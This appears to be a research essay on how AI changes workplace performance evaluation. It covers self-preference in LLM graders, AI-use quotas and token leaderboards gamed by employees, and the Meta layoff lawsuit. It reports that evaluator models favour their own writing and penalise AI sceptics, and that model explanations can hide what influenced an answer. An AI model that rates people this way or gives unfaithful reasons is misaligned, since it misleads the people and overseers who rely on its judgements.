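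Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell. Among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether people or ChatGPT graded them. But the choice of judge also changed the length, and captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer. Longer captions contain more detail, which graders reward. An extra 100 characters added about one point to the graduate students' grades and half a point to ChatGPT's. The 22 extra characters therefore added roughly 0.22 points to the graduate students' grades, and subtracting those points turns a 0.10-point lead for the captions written for ChatGPT into a 0.12-point deficit.

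An employer who wants short captions might care about quality at a given length, but the comparison doesn't measure that cleanly. Writing 250 characters is average for people judged by ChatGPT but more than most people write for a human judge, so someone who writes that much for a human may be more motivated. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but people who then chose to write the same amount may still differ.

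Without the adjustment, ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who had been writing for it, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. Those higher grades came from only two of the three students. The students' result is also less certain than the reported statistical test suggests, because the test appears to treat all 4,160 captions as independent even though each person wrote 20. An employer who trusts human judgement would have no good evidence that the captions got worse overall.

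The graduate students also gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, which helps explain why they slightly preferred the ChatGPT group's work. When the researchers compared captions with pasted text only to each other, and did the same for captions without it, the students' grades no longer differed between the groups, but ChatGPT's grades still did. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for length, because the choice of judge also affected how often people pasted text.

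People did worse by ChatGPT's standards when they were trying to please ChatGPT, perhaps because they cared less about its opinion. Participants with a human judge agreed more strongly that a high score would make them happier, regardless of the money (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale). *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites experiments in which even positive feedback from AI reduced people's effort and their interest in the work itself. Alternatively, participants may have guessed wrongly about what ChatGPT rewards.

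### What people think a machine wants

Such guesses can change how people describe themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect AI to assess them. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average rating was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor.

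These differences are modest, but they can matter near a cut-off. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. The calculation doesn't subtract participants who would pass only under human assessment.

If a model evaluates her work, the claims analyst might list her 640 closed files and leave out the afternoon she spent talking a client out of a lawsuit, even though a model could process a description of it. In exploratory results, people facing AI evaluation also described themselves as less creative and less attentive to ethical and social considerations.

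The effect disappeared when Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Promising that a person would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. An employer that explains what its model measures should prevent harmful wrong guesses, but it would also help employees game the model more effectively.

### Writing for a machine reader

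The caption experiment shows that long answers help with most readers, and its human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. Repeating the reader's own words seems to work particularly well when the reader is a model. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models each write a cover letter for each of 500 candidates (50 for each of ten jobs). Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. Because each candidate had eleven letters, the researchers could separate the effect of the letter from that of the candidate.

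When the evaluators saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity in meaning to the job advertisement more than any other feature the researchers measured. Its effect was nearly three times that of readability, the next largest. Some of this reward is reasonable because a good applicant does respond to the advertisement, but a letter can also score well by restating it. If a review form asks about "initiative" and "ownership", the analyst can write that she took the initiative on the backlog and showed ownership of it, without adding any facts.

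Style affects a model's marks most when an answer isn't clearly right or wrong. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with 180 answers in which researchers changed the wording but not the content. Informal or non-native phrasing lowered the marks that two models gave to essays, but made little difference in mathematics and programming. Most of a performance review is more like an essay than a mathematics problem, so its wording may affect the rating too.

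Stronger models still have this problem. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems, current as of April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers say the systems reward "style over substance".

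Models may also respond to opinions about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models that compared otherwise identical résumés tended to mark down candidates who expressed scepticism about AI, though differences in qualifications had a larger effect. If the analyst writes that she double-checks the model's summaries because they are often wrong, the model may rate her lower, even though checking is a good habit.

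### Models' preference for model-written text

An employee who lets a model write for her may not need to know any of these tactics. In their hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues changed only the summary at the top of each résumé. After they adjusted for measurable differences in quality, GPT-4o preferred its own summary to the human one by 82 percentage points, or about 91% to 9%. Models also chose their own summaries over human ones that human judges had found better.

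Most models still preferred their own version when they had only revised a person's summary, though usually less strongly. The analyst could therefore benefit from having her employer's model revise a self-assessment she wrote herself.

Studies of grading have found a similar preference. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models gave higher scores than human experts did to feedback the models had written for students, and lower scores than the experts did to feedback from teaching assistants.

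Xu and colleagues suspect that models favour their own writing because they can implicitly recognise it, but the preference might instead come from familiarity. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that is easy for a model to predict, whoever wrote it. Pagan and colleagues' results fit the familiarity explanation better, because measurable features of the letters explained the differences in scores almost as well as knowing which model had written them. If familiarity is the cause, employers will not help much by hiding the author's identity, since the familiar style remains.

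Some of the preference for model-written text may be deserved, at least by the scoring criteria. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, reanalysed scores that three Korean literature students had given to six essays by school pupils and 24 by models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the pupils' 53.4. Nearly half of the gap came from spelling and suitably formal language, and all three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The pupils did best, or tied for best, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly about those qualities.

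The sample was very small, and the readers had helped design the scoring rules after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays. But the result suggests that replacing the model with a person will not fix a form that gives many points for polish. If almost everyone submits model-written text, they will all get those points, and their scores will differ only on the qualities readers disagree about.

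Which model candidates use matters less than whether they use one. Pagan and colleagues looked for cases in which a weaker candidate with a letter from one model displaced a stronger candidate with a letter from another. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places this way, in addition to the roughly two who lost them even when everyone used the same model. The strong candidates in that pairing had letters from a small, free model that runs on a laptop.

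### Which defences have researchers tested?

The easiest defence is to tell the model to ignore who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues found that this reduced LLaMA 3.3's preference for its own summaries over human ones from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. An employer would have to test the instruction on the model it uses before relying on it.

Using several graders worked better. When two small models voted alongside the main one and the majority decided, the preference fell to between 23 and 30 points for all three. Two voters choosing at random would also have reduced it. They would agree with each other half the time and decide the result themselves. The main model would decide only the other half, so its preference would shrink by half, from 82 points to 41. The small models did better than that, but Xu and colleagues measured how much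 the panel favoured machine-written text, not whether it chose the better résumé, so the panel could have become less biased partly by getting worse at telling good résumés from bad ones.

Adding a second model as a grader can also help an employer detect favouritism. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical method that compares scores from two models from different families and from human experts. If one model gives unusually high scores to text from its own family and the other graders don't, the employer has evidence of favouritism. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) proposes using a small set of essays marked by people to estimate a model's errors and correct its scores. The errors differ between qualities, so a single correction for the whole form would not be enough. Employers would also need to repeat the exercise, because a sample marked before employees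 learn to write for the model doesn't show how they write afterwards.

Comparing people in groups, which made ratings less lenient, does not remove the preference for machine-written text. Xu and colleagues' simulated employers compared ten résumés at once and had to choose four, and candidates who used the employer's model still had an advantage. Many of the caption writers also pasted text, even though they were competing for a limited number of bonuses.

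Giving the model facts to compare with the text is more promising. When Pagan and colleagues showed evaluators each candidate's CV along with the letter, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. GPT-4o-mini, whose letters echoed the advertisement most, went from an advantage of 0.44 to a disadvantage of 0.05. But adding the CV didn't help with every evaluator, as DeepSeek V3.2 ranked the writing models more unevenly with it than without it.

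A CV is also just another account by the candidate, or at least one the evaluator can't verify. An employer rating its own staff can use better evidence, such as the claims system's count of closed files. But the service employee's padded entries would also be in the company's records, so his self-assessment would match them if a model compared the two.

These experiments also don't test how employees respond to a defence. Pagan and colleagues asked for ordinary tailored letters, not letters designed to exploit a particular evaluator. An employee who learns that the model compares her text with a database has a reason to improve the database.

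Random checks by a person could make padding less worthwhile. In the earlier example, an hour of padding earns 2 points and an hour of real work earns 1. Suppose a checker catches a padded hour with probability q and deducts P points for it. An hour of padding then earns 2 − qP points on average, which is less than an hour of real work earns if qP is greater than 1. If the company only cancels the 2 false points, it has to catch more than half of the padding. If it can check only a tenth of the records, it has to deduct more than 10 points each time, and 10 points is a whole day's score for real work. A penalty that large would be hard to defend if the checker sometimes mistook thorough notes for padding.

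## What do employers measure when employees work with AI?

When an employee works with AI, her employer may not know how much of the work is hers. Suppose the hypothetical insurance company gives its claims analysts a language model that reads each file and drafts a decision. One analyst used to close 640 files a year, and a weaker colleague closed 400. The model helps most with the parts of the job that he found hard, so he now closes 700 and she closes 740. If luck alone can move a year's count by 50 files, the company could clearly tell who was the better analyst from the old gap of 240, but it can't from the new gap of 40.

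How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. A company that pays a bonus for closed files can keep counting them, since its clients don't care who drafted the decisions. But if it wants to promote one of the two analysts to handle disputes, where the model is little help, it needs to know what each can do without the model. The model could also widen the gap between them by helping the better analyst more. The count would then still identify the more useful employee, but it would partly reflect how much each gains from the model.

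In a survey that monday.com commissioned, managers reported that they could not tell whose thinking they were judging. The company sells software for managing work, so it has an interest in the finding, but the worry is reasonable because a finished report can look the same whether or not the employee who submitted it understood it.

Some employers have therefore looked for other things to measure, and the easiest is how much AI an employee uses, because software logs it automatically. Terkowitz (2026), a senior engineer at Amazon, thinks it is best to judge people by long-term outcomes. But he explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends, so Amazon has sometimes used "input metrics" such as the adoption of AI tools.

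### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how such a measure affects people's work. It studies a large Chinese maker of medical devices with about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025, the company gave its non-production staff access to an AI assistant that combined DeepSeek's language models with the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to profile the customer and write a pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees had sent it a query by the end of the month.

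On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short once would get a formal warning, and those who did so repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order seems to have led more people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. Every branch received the order at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and some employees would have tried the assistant anyway. But it is hard to think of another reason for the share to triple in the month after the order. The other 41% had still never used it by the end of June, so either enforcement was patchy or many people preferred to pay the fine.

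Less encouragingly, 12% of employees who used the assistant in a given month sent exactly 200 queries, the quota, and only 5% sent more than 220. This suggests that some were asking questions to meet the quota rather than because their work required it. In an earlier case note, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, Gong, Li and Pu (2026) report that the company issued warnings only below 180 queries, so employees who sent exactly 200 sent 20 more than they needed to avoid one.

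The timing of queries was also suspicious. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8%. Employees were apparently catching up before the deadline.

Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query, which researchers who study gaming rarely have. They counted a query as repeated if the same employee had already sent an identical one that month. They used a language model to classify each query as related to work or not, given the employee's position and department. On a sample of 1,000 queries, its classifications agreed well with the majority view of three human readers (.815 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Under the quota, 31% of queries were repeated, personal or otherwise off-task.

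This figure probably understates the padding. It would have missed an employee who changed one word before sending a question again, or a salesperson who asked what a familiar product was for. The researchers also could not see whether anyone used the answers.

### What happened when the company halved the quota

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the quota to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight over the following months, while 15 still enforced the old quota in December. Because the branches switched at different times, the researchers could estimate the effect of the cut.

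They compared how employees' behaviour changed in branches that had switched with how it changed over the same period in branches that had not. To take made-up numbers, suppose employees in one branch send 110 queries a month before the switch and 70 after it, a fall of 40. In a branch that keeps the old quota, the average falls from 100 to 90 over the same months, perhaps because of a holiday. The estimated effect of the lower quota is then

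(70 − 110) − (90 − 100) = −30 queries.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The actual estimates appear below, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Effect of the lower quota, per employee per month | Estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −40 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −32 to −20 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −12 to +6 |
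| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +14% |

The total number of queries fell by about 30% relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The estimated drop in work-related queries was small and could easily be chance, though the range also includes a loss of a dozen a month. The monthly number of queries most closely tied to an employee's own job rose by 11.5, but a company that tracked only the total would have concluded that its employees were losing interest in AI.

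The method assumes that, without the cut, queries and sales would have changed by the same amount in the branches that switched as in the others. This could be wrong, because local HR teams decided when to switch. A branch that acts on a memo at once may have better managers, and its sales might have risen anyway. Gong and colleagues found no sign of this. The two groups had followed similar trends before the switch, and neither staff characteristics nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch. However, employees in branches that eventually switched had averaged 88 queries a month beforehand, compared with 67 in the others, a difference that could be chance with so few branches. The record of earlier AI use also covers only four months for the branches that switched in July.

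The sales result is the most striking and the least certain. It comes from more than 500 salespeople in only eight branches, though it held up when the researchers left out each branch in turn and when they used a statistical test suited to small numbers of branches. But a 7% rise is large for the amount of work saved. Even if a padded query took five minutes, sending 26 fewer would free about two hours, a little over 1% of a working month. The timing may have mattered more, because employees did much of their padding in the last days of the month, when it may have crowded out sales work. Gong and colleagues also suggest that salespeople used the assistant better once they were no longer filling a quota, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

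The original quota may have been higher than necessary, since first use did not slow when branches lowered the target to 100 and, if anything, rose briefly. But the study does not show that the original order was a mistake. The order may have brought in users who later found the assistant helpful, and a quota of 100 might not have attracted as many new users from the start. The study also does not show that 100 is the right number, because padding continued under the lower quota, when 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task and 11% of active employees stopped at exactly 100.

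In the case note, salespeople who sent more queries in total tended to sell less, while those who sent more work-related queries tended to sell more. These are only correlations, but a manager at this company who took a high query count as a sign of a good salesperson when writing a performance review would often have been wrong.

### Leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

A quota at least gives employees a point at which they can stop, whereas an employee who wants to top a leaderboard has to use more AI than everyone else. Technology companies often count this use in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes, each about four characters long.

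A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's platform for developing software with AI. Some employees gave AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) pointless jobs to climb the leaderboard. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026. The company said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

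The leaderboard's connection to performance reviews is disputed. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff their token counts would not affect their reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. Mediaweek, summarising 404 Media's report, describes an employee who cheated after being told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. This single anonymous account doesn't establish that the manager had looked at KiroRank, but an employee who is told this in a review has good reason to raise their token count, whatever the official policy is.

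On 27 October, Amazon published revised guidance for its software engineers, along with an explanation by Terkowitz. He calls usage metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could increase costs. He also criticises counting lines of code, an older measure that encourages needless complexity. If engineers find that AI doesn't help with their work, he calls this "a finding, not a failing", and they should document why and tell their manager.

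Even so, Amazon has kept the metrics. Terkowitz writes that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that engineers and managers may use them with care when thinking about careers and performance. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that this leaves open whether the metrics are used in formal reviews or promotion decisions.

Terkowitz gives no figures for the correlation. It may well exist, since teams that deliver a lot may do so partly because they use AI well. But good engineers may also be quicker to adopt any useful tool, in which case making a weaker engineer use more tokens would not make him deliver more. The correlation is also likely to weaken once people know their managers look at the number, as Goodhart's law predicts. At the Chinese company, where employees faced fines, the correlation between total use and sales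 was negative.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports a more useful suggestion in the guidance. Managers should find out why people around the 10th percentile of AI use use it so little, and check whether the output of those around the 90th percentile has risen to match their use. Managers can then include what they learn in the review, rather than just the number. Engineers still have an incentive to inflate their usage, though. Some will always be in the bottom tenth, and if they use AI more to avoid being questioned, others will take their place.

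Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments. Tilo describes it as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than the number of tokens they use. An agent left running on a pointless task should not improve that score, but someone still has to decide which code is useful. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and an engineer who asks a model one question that week counts towards the target.

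Meta's best-known leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", was also unofficial. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that one employee built it. It tracked token use across more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which Munis calculates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Two days after the news site The Information reported on the leaderboard, its creator took it down, saying the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

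The company has a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers. It had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January of that year it changed its review system to offer its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more. None of these reports connects bonuses to token counts. But an employee who knows her AI use matters, and can see only one measure of it, may reasonably assume that a higher number is safer.

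Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defends heavy AI use. He says his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". That may be true of this engineer, who was presumably very good to begin with, but it is weak evidence that a colleague who spends as much is also more productive, because the colleague's agents may do nothing useful.

The better argument for rewarding use is that people are slow to change their habits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. He also worries that they will use more of whatever they are rewarded for using. The Chinese company's experience supports him on both points. An employer could reward only the first try, for example by asking each employee to complete one real task with the tool. This would encourage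 reluctant employees and give them little opportunity to inflate their use, though none of these companies reports having tested it.

### Grading AI use without counting it

*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that managers at Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, now consider AI in performance reviews. About half of employees have set goals such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of AI agents. Tim Seamans, who leads the company's AI efforts, says it wants to reward employees for the value they create and how they rethink their work, and that it does not reward them for how much they use AI or how much time AI saves them.

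Employers have two reasons to ignore saved time, even though saving time is the most common argument for using AI. An employer gains only if the employee does something useful with the time. The amount saved is also a comparison with work that never took place, so if the claims analyst says that a report took one hour instead of four, nobody can check the four-hour figure.

Mimecast's alternatives also have problems. It ties part of its bonuses to company-wide results, which are harder for one person to manipulate but don't measure how well each employee worked. Seamans says that an individual employee without an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated below "meeting expectations". Managers have long judged general traits such as mindset poorly, and two managers could easily disagree about who has this one.

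Mimecast's own AI agents still send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and "token efficiency", and suggest "champions" to praise on team calls. These reports will probably influence managers when they judge an employee's mindset, even though the policy is not to reward use. Stoller's account is based on an interview with the executive in charge, and Mimecast has published no evidence on whether the resulting ratings are any better.

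### What customers' ratings measure once AI helps

Employers can instead keep their existing measures, but AI may change what those measures record. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The agents had less than a year in the job and handled returns, refunds and similar problems by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they used them in about a fifth of their chats.

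Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. Their average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, from 3.46 across all agents. The share of ratings that were a 1 or a 2 fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. These figures measure the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not an agent used it. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

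The assistant made customers happier with the service but had no detectable effect on whether they came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after nearly four in ten chats. Alibaba treats these repeat contacts as a measure of whether the agent solved the problem. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant could not authorise a refund that the rules did not allow. If company rules largely determine whether a problem gets solved, then repeat contacts, though apparently more objective than customer satisfaction, partly measure those rules, and an agent deserves only some of the credit or blame for how often customers come back.

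An average rise of 0.04 points would hardly affect anyone's review, but the effect varied widely among agents. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their ratings before the experiment. With the assistant, ratings in the lowest fifth rose by an estimated 0.81 points, while those in the top fifth fell by 0.28. Among agents who had the assistant, the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 1.82 points to 0.87. An employer using these ratings to decide bonuses would see much less difference between its best and worst agents than a month earlier.

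The top agents' service also seems to have got worse on measures that did not depend on customers' opinions. Their customers came back slightly more often, and the best agents took longer to reply when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routine. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top ones spent more time in other chats between messages, although the evidence for this is weaker.

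The differences between fifths may partly reflect luck. Agents with the worst ratings in one month usually do better in the next, because some of them were just unlucky, and the best usually do worse. Comparing agents with others from the same fifth who lacked the assistant would remove this effect. But the paper's main equation subtracts the same daily changes for all agents, and if the estimates for each fifth do too, they may include some of this effect. The overall averages don't have this problem.

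The experiment also shows that a count of AI use can mislead. Agents in the lowest fifth used the assistant at a rate of 39%, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. A manager who ranked these agents by AI use would have tended to put the worst-rated people first, and telling the top-rated agents to use it more might have made their service worse. These were new employees working with a model from early 2024, so the best agents might gain from a current one, but a company would have to measure their service to find out.

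Ratings can also affect an agent's later work. Alibaba's software uses past performance when it assigns customers, so an agent whose scores improve because of AI may get different customers. Her next scores would reflect her own skill, the AI's help and the new mix of customers.

Measures of individual output have a related weakness, because AI can shift work from one employee to another. Osmonbekov reports that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, complained about AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review. The sender's output goes up, while the reviewer's may go down even though she found the errors.

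### Credit for AI-assisted work

Managers who can't tell how much an employee contributed may judge her by whether she used AI at all, usually unfavourably. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and the experiments found that others did think so. According to a poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants judged employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got help from other sources or none. In a hiring task where participants had money at stake, those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

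The comparison with other kinds of help suggests that evaluators object to more than the help itself. If a manager thinks less of an analyst when a model checks her figures but not when a colleague does, she had help in both cases, so he is reacting to AI itself or to an assumption that people who use it make less effort.

Reviewers can rate employees as less competent for using AI even when the work is the same. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

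Some of this penalty may be reasonable. The reviewers were rating the engineer's competence, and good code, like a convincing self-assessment, is weaker evidence of competence if a model may have written it. Marking down the code itself would clearly be a mistake. But this defence of the penalty does not easily explain why women and older workers lost more, since the code was the same for everyone. The difference suggests that reviewers relied on stereotypes when they were unsure how much the engineer had done.

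*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) provides evidence that evaluators penalise reliance on AI even after allowing for accuracy. The evaluators were workers who had already been judged for their own use of AI. They scored workers who had accepted different numbers of an AI's recommendations. Accuracy mattered most, but accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's score more than one wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores clearly responded to AI use, 69 gave lower scores for greater use. When workers knew that an evaluator would see how much they relied on AI, they relied on it less.

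Penalizing workers for relying on AI can reward worse work. A worker who relied less on AI could be rated above someone whose answers were 10 percentage points more accurate. In a claims department, an analyst who ignored the model's correct warning and paid a false claim might look more capable than a colleague who accepted the warning.

More recent research suggests that the penalty is not universal. *Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 review of studies on how people react to colleagues who use AI, concludes that the reactions depend on circumstances. In some conditions, using AI reduced the burden on teammates and helped the user gain status. Attitudes may also change as AI becomes more common, since the people who penalised it in the hiring task were those who did not use it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants judged strangers, and a manager who has worked with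 the analyst for years may care less about how she wrote one report.

Where the penalty does exist, it conflicts with the incentives at companies that track AI use. An employee may need a high token count to satisfy her employer, but risk her reputation if colleagues learn that AI helped with her best work. Researchers at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business describe people hiding their AI use altogether. An employee facing both pressures could run agents on trivial tasks to raise her count and present the model's useful contributions as her own. Her manager would then see heavy AI use, but not in the work where it helped.

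An employer could learn more about the two claims analysts by looking at the files where the model was wrong. Suppose an auditor later finds 40 bad drafts among each analyst's files, and one analyst had corrected 30 of hers while her colleague had corrected 10. Their totals of 740 and 700 files barely distinguish them, but the difference in corrections is hard to attribute to luck. The comparison is fair only if both analysts had the same model and similar files. It also requires someone to find the bad drafts independently, and it covers only one part of the job. But it credits analysts for work the model did not do, and they would gain nothing from using more tokens or hiding how many they used.

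## Does a manager's approval keep a person responsible for the rating?

An auditor can later check whether the claims analyst was right to accept a model's draft decision on a file. In December, her manager similarly approves a model's draft of her review. Others in a calibration meeting may question his rating, but probably not how he reached it. Employers still rely on a manager's approval to show that a person is in charge. JPMorgan holds staff responsible for the reviews they submit, and Citi has managers finalise every draft.

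The manager's signature shows who approved the rating. Accountability also requires someone with authority over the rating, someone who can give the reasons for it, and a way to correct it. A manager who rates people from his own notes can provide all three, even if he rates badly. When a vendor builds the tool, HR configures it and a model drafts the reasons, the authority, the ability to explain the rating and the means of correcting it may be split among several people or missing.

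### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the hypothetical insurance company buys a tool that suggests a rating and drafts the reasons for it. HR bases 40% of the rating on the number of closed files, and nobody thinks to adjust for leave. The analyst takes three months of medical leave and closes 480 files in the other nine, the same monthly rate as a colleague who closes 640 in a full year. The tool suggests a 2 and writes that she "struggled to maintain the team's pace". Her manager has eleven other reviews to finish and approves the rating and the draft.

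The manager appears to have authority over the rating, because he can type a different number. But if HR requires a written case and a director's signature for every change, he can save himself an hour by agreeing. He also has no say over the 40%, which HR chose, or over the model, which the vendor may replace without telling him.

The analyst then asks why she got a 2. The reason is that the tool compared nine months of work with twelve, but her manager, HR and the vendor would have to combine what they know to discover this. Her manager can repeat what is in the draft, HR knows about the 40% but has never worked with her, and the vendor knows how the software combines its inputs but has never seen her record.

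If she appeals, HR may raise her rating to a 3. But unless HR also changes the setting, the next person who takes leave will have the same problem.

Nobody in this example has to act in bad faith. HR can say that the manager approved the rating, the manager can say that he used the company's tool, and the vendor can say that its customer chose the weights, and all three would be telling the truth.

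### Reasons written after the rating

In the example, the software assigned the 2 before the model wrote anything about the analyst's pace. A model given a rating and a record can usually find something in the record to support the rating. If the software had assigned a 4, the draft could have cited her work with the two trainees as a strength. A manager can test for this by asking the model to justify both a 2 and a 4 from the same record. If both justifications are convincing, neither helps him decide which rating she deserves.

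Having the model write its reasons first may not be enough. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but a newer model's explanation could also leave out something that affected its answer. In a performance review, that might be last year's rating or the employee's dialect.

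A manager can also choose the rating himself and use a model to invent the reasons. Suppose he gives the analyst a 3 because his budget allows only two 4s, then has a model write feedback telling her to show "more strategic ownership". She may spend a year trying to do so and get another 3. If she appeals, proving that she showed plenty of ownership won't address the budget limit that led to her rating.

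### The lawsuit against Meta

On 13 July 2026, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company in a federal court in California. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had chosen to lay off. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that all 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation. About half had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or family care.

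The plaintiffs allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems they name:

- Metamate, the company's internal chatbot
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
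- dashboards showing how many AI tokens each person used
- AI-assisted performance reviews

The plaintiffs claim that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" during medical or family leave, and that Meta did not adjust for this. *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes one plaintiff's allegation that her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap in her activity instead of excluding it. For example, if a dashboard adds up tokens over 90 days, someone who was on leave for the first 60 will have a third of the total of a colleague who used tokens at the same rate. An employer can correct this by dividing by days worked, but only if the software has the leave dates or a reviewer sees enough of the calculation to notice the problem.

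Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Linh Doan, a director in its HR department, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders had selected people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. She also said Meta had not selected any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, reports that Meta also denied treating AI usage as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews.

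Doan's list includes past performance ratings. A leader who picked names by hand from a list of old ratings would have made the decision personally, but would also have carried over any unfairness in the ratings. Tilo (2026), in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, describes an allegation that one manager linked an employee's lower rating to the "broken time" when an injury had kept him from working. If that is true, the manager penalised the absence without help from software. People may therefore have made every decision, as Meta says, and some employees may still have lost their jobs because they had taken leave.

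Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to block the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the plaintiffs could not show how Meta had chosen whom to lay off, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He also thought that arbitrators could later remedy most of their losses, such as pay and health insurance. Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored and might have to leave the country, so he ordered the company to explain how and why it had selected them, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

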